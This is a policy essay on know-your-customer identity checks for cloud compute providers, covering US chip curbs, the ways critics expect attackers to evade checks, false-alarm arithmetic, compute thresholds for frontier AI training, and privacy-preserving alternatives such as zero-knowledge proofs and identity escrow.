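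In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Some of them presumably rent servers, and a verified name would give investigators a lead. But the agency also said the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

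### What the November 2026 rule has done so far

The new limit on remote access seems to have had an effect within two weeks. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget, according to the extract in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). The AI company Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

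Most of this comes from unnamed insiders, and plans can change. It also supports a licensing rule that depends on knowing who owns a few large customers, but it does not show that a web host should check the passport of somebody who rents a five-dollar server.

The restriction may also deprive the US government of some information. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that open cloud access gave Washington insight into what Chinese technology companies were doing, and leverage over them. A Chinese company that moves to domestic chips leaves no records with a provider that American officials can reach.

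Smuggling is another way around the rule, and no check on cloud customers would find smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. That is almost exactly King's lower estimate for rentals.

### Why critics expect hackers to get through

The people the government most wants to find would try hardest to avoid an identity check. ITIF expected hackers to use stolen payment details, hide behind networks of shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had already verified.

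Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, similarly objected that an identity check depends on attackers telling the truth about who and where they are. An attacker who steals the password to an American company's existing account looks like a U.S. person and never has to pass the check.

The attack may also be over before anybody opens the file. Voci cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2023 took 62 minutes on average to spread from the first computer they broke into, and two minutes in the fastest case.

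In September 2023 the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives, opposed the identity checks in Executive Order 13984. It concluded that they "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure, as quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. NSTAC also found no consistent way to distinguish foreign from domestic abusers quickly and accurately at a large scale, in a passage that ITIF quotes.

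All these critics represent or often side with companies that would have to pay for the checks. But the government has not published figures that refute them. The coalition complained that, three years after the order, there was still no reliable data on which cloud products attackers used, how much damage they did with them, or how much of that damage the checks would prevent.

Attackers can also rent servers from foreign cloud companies, which Voci says generally do not verify identities. They can attack an American hospital from a server in another country just as well as from one in Virginia. Banks have less of this problem because most governments follow common standards against money laundering, but no similar standards exist for cloud companies.

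Resellers make identity checks harder still. Reuters reported in 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid an intermediary about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) for access to Amazon's cloud. If Amazon had checked only its direct customer, it would have identified the intermediary rather than the university. At $2 per chip-hour, the money would buy about 14,000 chip-hours, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is far too little to trigger any rule aimed at the largest AI models.

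An identity check can still be useful even if it misses some attackers. Stolen identities cost money, their sellers sometimes get caught, and many criminals are careless. It is also much harder to invent a company that could plausibly spend $100 million on computing than to use a stolen passport, so the critics are most convincing about small accounts.

Rules also do little without enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, the researchers who recount this history, nevertheless favor checks on the largest cloud customers.

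### Why most flags would be wrong

An identity check would raise mostly false alarms because attackers are rare. Software that looks for training runs among every customer's jobs has the same problem. Suppose cloud companies have one million customers, 100 of them attackers, and the check flags 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else. The 90 percent figure is generous if many attackers use stolen identities.

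attackers flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

others flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of flags that are right = 90 ÷ 10,089 ≈ 0.9 percent

About one flag in a hundred is correct. If a reviewer spent twenty minutes on each, the time BIS assumed for an identity check, the reviews would take about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. That is a reasonable amount of work for finding 90 attackers. The greater burden falls on the 9,999 other flagged customers, who would have to explain themselves, or would lose their accounts if the host decided that keeping them wasn't worth the effort.

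Even if the check flagged all 100 attackers, still only 1 percent of the flags would be right. Reducing false alarms would help far more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the check would wrongly flag about 100 people, and nearly half of the flags would be right. Running a second check of the same quality as the original on everyone flagged would do about as well, leaving 81 attackers and 100 others, but only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. They may not, since a refugee's unusual travel document, for example, could easily fail both.

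Identity records are likely to be more useful for identifying attackers after an attack than for spotting them in advance. An investigator who has traced an attack to a particular server only needs to learn who rented it, rather than pick one customer out of a million. But providers must keep a million files so that investigators can open perhaps a hundred, and some of those will name a person whose identity the attacker stole.

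### Limiting checks to the largest AI users

If a rule covers only a few hundred customers, a 1 percent error rate produces a few mistakes. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checking only customers who use about as much computing power as the most advanced AI models require. They suggested starting with a threshold of roughly the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost $50 million to train by the estimate they cite. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold in 2023. Providers could calculate each customer's use from their invoices.

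Those few customers would have to disclose a lot. A company might have to provide proof of incorporation and lists of its directors and board members. Its owners and key staff might have to give any aliases, their date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identification number.

Egan and Heim proposed that providers report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, whereas section 7.308 covered any foreigner training a qualifying model. Some of the suggested warning signs are rather broad, however, such as a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern. A provider could therefore report a startup because one of its directors also teaches in Shanghai.

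The threshold decides who has to go through all this. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and costs about $139 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁴ needs a hundredth of that.

| Threshold | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
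| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | $1.4 million | Well-funded startups, national research projects, some university groups |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | Established AI companies |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | A small number of the richest AI developers |

The assumed speed is realistic for chips of the H100 generation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which works out to about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. Newer chips are faster. KIberblick counts a B200 as about 2.3 H100s, so the largest run in the table would take about 31 million B200-hours. Assuming Tencent's Japanese contract runs for three years, the company pays about $3 per B200-hour, and at that price the run would cost a little over $90 million. Rental prices vary considerably, but a customer who reaches 10²⁶ FLOP is clearly spending at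 least tens of millions of dollars.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. A rule limited to foreign customers would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would also miss models that governments care about. DeepSeek-V3 alarmed many American officials when it became widely known in January 2025, but training it took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used its own chips, so no cloud company would have noticed. Even now, a competitor could do a training run of that size on rented chips without a license. The November rule allows a data center to supply Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s, which would finish the run in about four months.

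That limit is low by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let many countries import 790 million TPP of chips over three years, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The limit for Chinese customers is about 1.5 percent of that amount.

Any threshold will need to change, and that carries a risk for privacy. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to review the threshold regularly and thought it might have to come down, or go up if society became better at coping with AI. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold that followed it would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ in less than seven years, and a rule written for a few giant companies would then cover universities. Congress could prevent this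 by setting a floor that only a new law could lower.

Customers can also stay just under a threshold, as ITIF pointed out, or split a job between providers. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch this but noted that antitrust law might restrict them.

They could also switch to a different kind of service. IAPS wants the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act to cover managed platforms, where the cloud company runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and the model. Otherwise, a company could train its model there. This change would affect few people if it came with a high threshold, but without one it could expose many ordinary software developers to the export rules. IAPS cautions against giving the government sweeping authority over everyday software.

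A rule can also cover customers from fewer countries. Voci asked BIS to check only customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt close allies. That would have spared the researcher in Lisbon, since Portugal is in NATO, but it would also have made a stolen Portuguese passport more useful for evading the checks.

### Designs that hold less data

A provider could destroy each passport scan after checking it and keep a short note, if the government accepted that in an audit. Investigators would lose little, because the name and address would stay on file. Some age checks already work this way.

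A digital credential replaces the scan with a signed electronic document that a government office puts on the customer's phone. In the usual design, called selective disclosure, the office converts each fact, such as name or nationality, into a code by mixing it with a random number, and then signs the list of codes. To prove their nationality, the customer shows it along with its random number. The provider recalculates the code and finds it on the signed list, but learns nothing from the other codes. The signed list looks the same every time, so companies that compare records can recognize the same person. Issuing many single-use copies reduces this problem.

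A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces somebody that a statement is true without telling them anything else. A customer's phone could use one to prove to a cloud provider that it holds a document with a valid government signature and that the nationality in it is not on a list of restricted countries. The provider would see neither the document nor the nationality, and each new proof would look different from the last. Google introduced such proofs for age checks in its Wallet app in 2025, but no cloud company is known to accept one instead of an identity check.

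This would suit the American citizen in Lisbon, who only needs to prove their status. The credential would have to come from a passport rather than a driver's license. Apple and Google already let people create a digital ID from a US passport, mainly for use at airport security.

Whether the Portuguese researcher could provide less data depends on what the government wants. If it only wants to keep out people from restricted countries, proof of status is enough. If it wants to trace attackers later, proof of status is not enough, because the provider would have no name to give it.

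Cryptographers have a partial solution called identity escrow. The customer's phone encrypts their legal name so that only a court can read it, and proves to the provider that the encrypted name matches the credential. A thief who breaks into the provider can't read the names. After an attack, an investigator can ask a judge to unlock only the name of the customer involved. Anyone who steals the court's key can unlock every name, so designers usually split the key between several institutions. No government is known to use this method for cloud accounts.

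The European Union is building the largest system of digital credentials. Under a 2024 regulation, every member state must offer its residents an identity wallet by the end of 2026. Companies must register which data they intend to request and may not ask for more. The regulation encourages zero-knowledge proofs, but the first technical standards rely on selective disclosure. A group of cryptographers criticized that method in 2024 because it can make people traceable. The researcher in Lisbon could use a wallet instead of sending a passport scan if the American provider agreed to accept the wallet, but a customer in Jakarta would not have one.

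Hardware could reveal only how much computing a customer uses. Many advanced chips contain a secret key for signing data about the chip, a process called attestation. Recent Nvidia chips use it to prove that their confidential mode is switched on. Researchers have proposed that chips also count their operations and sign the total. A regulator would then learn, for example, that a customer had used 3 × 10²⁴ operations in March, but not what the customer had used them for.

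Signed totals would mainly help with providers that the government doesn't trust, because an honest provider's invoices already give nearly the same information. But those providers have physical access to their machines, and in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to an Intel server could extract its attestation key with less than $1,000 of equipment.

Courts can also restrict who sees existing records. A law could require officials to get a judge's approval before obtaining account records, and make each approval expire after, say, 90 days.

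| Design | What it hides | What it cannot prove | Use in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying documents | The passport image | That the check was careful; who owns a company | Some age checks |
| Selective disclosure | Every fact the customer does not show | Who owns a company; whether the holder is the person using the server | Digital driver's licenses in some US states |
| EU identity wallet | The same, with limits on what companies may request | The same, and it helps only people who have one | Due by the end of the month |
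| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except the status | The same, and it leaves no name to trace | Some age checks; no known use by cloud companies |
| Signed hardware totals | The model, the data and the code | Who the customer is; whether a run is training | Chips can sign statements, but signed totals for regulators are still a research idea |
| Judge's approval with an expiry date | The file, from officials without an order | Nothing about the customer | Warrants for contents in the US, but not for most account records |

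None of these designs detects a job that a customer has split among several providers. To detect one, providers have to compare customers. They could use private set intersection, which lets two companies find out which names appear on both their lists without learning anything about the other names. But it works only if the customer uses the same name at both companies, and a careful evader would set up a separate firm for each. So a rule about very large training runs probably needs some information on who owns the companies involved, but this reason doesn't justify collecting that information under a rule about small accounts.

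### Weighing a certain cost against an uncertain danger

A general identity check burdens every customer from the day it begins, while its benefit depends on attacks that may never happen. Suppose each check costs the provider $39, as BIS estimates, and the average customer would pay $20 to avoid the trouble and the loss of privacy. For a million customers, the total cost is $59 million. If a typical attack does $1 million of damage, the checks must prevent 59 attacks to be worth it. If there are 100 attackers who each attack once, the checks must stop more than half of them, which looks unlikely if stolen identities are easy to buy.

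The same calculation favors a narrow rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. Checking 100 very large AI customers at the higher price would cost $450,000. If those checks had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a billion-dollar disaster, their expected benefit would be $1 million.

These figures are assumed, and an average hides the people who would lose the most. Most customers might value their privacy at $20, but for a dissident the loss could be enormous. Dollar figures also don't capture that a customer cannot take back a leaked passport or a name that has reached a hostile government. The estimate of the danger can also be wrong in either direction. Rented computers might play only a small part in serious attacks, or AI might make them far more dangerous than they are now.

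When a rule does immediate harm that is hard to undo, and its benefit is uncertain, it makes sense to find out more before making it permanent. An expiry date forces the government to do that by making the agencies that use the system show that it works. Otherwise critics have to prove that it is useless, even though those agencies hold most of the evidence. The agencies could publish how many investigations used the identity files, how many of the names were false, and how many honest customers the checks had shut out.

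The date has to be far enough away for an effect to show. If there are about 100 attacks a year, chance would typically move the number up or down by about 10, so a fall to 80 in one year could be luck. A fall in the three-year total from 300 to 240 would be much more convincing, because chance would typically move that total by only about 17. Commerce could learn even more by starting the checks with some providers and comparing them with the rest.

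Expiry dates have drawbacks. Companies may not invest in good security for a system that could end in three years, and Congress could let a useful rule lapse through neglect. Renewal can also become routine, as it has with the cyber emergency behind the cloud rules. A law could at least require new evidence for each renewal.

Both the rule and the records need an expiry date. If the rule lapsed but providers kept the files, customers would still face leaks and subpoenas with no benefit. The law could require providers to delete, within say 90 days after the rule lapses, everything they had collected only for the check, except files that an investigator had already asked them to preserve.
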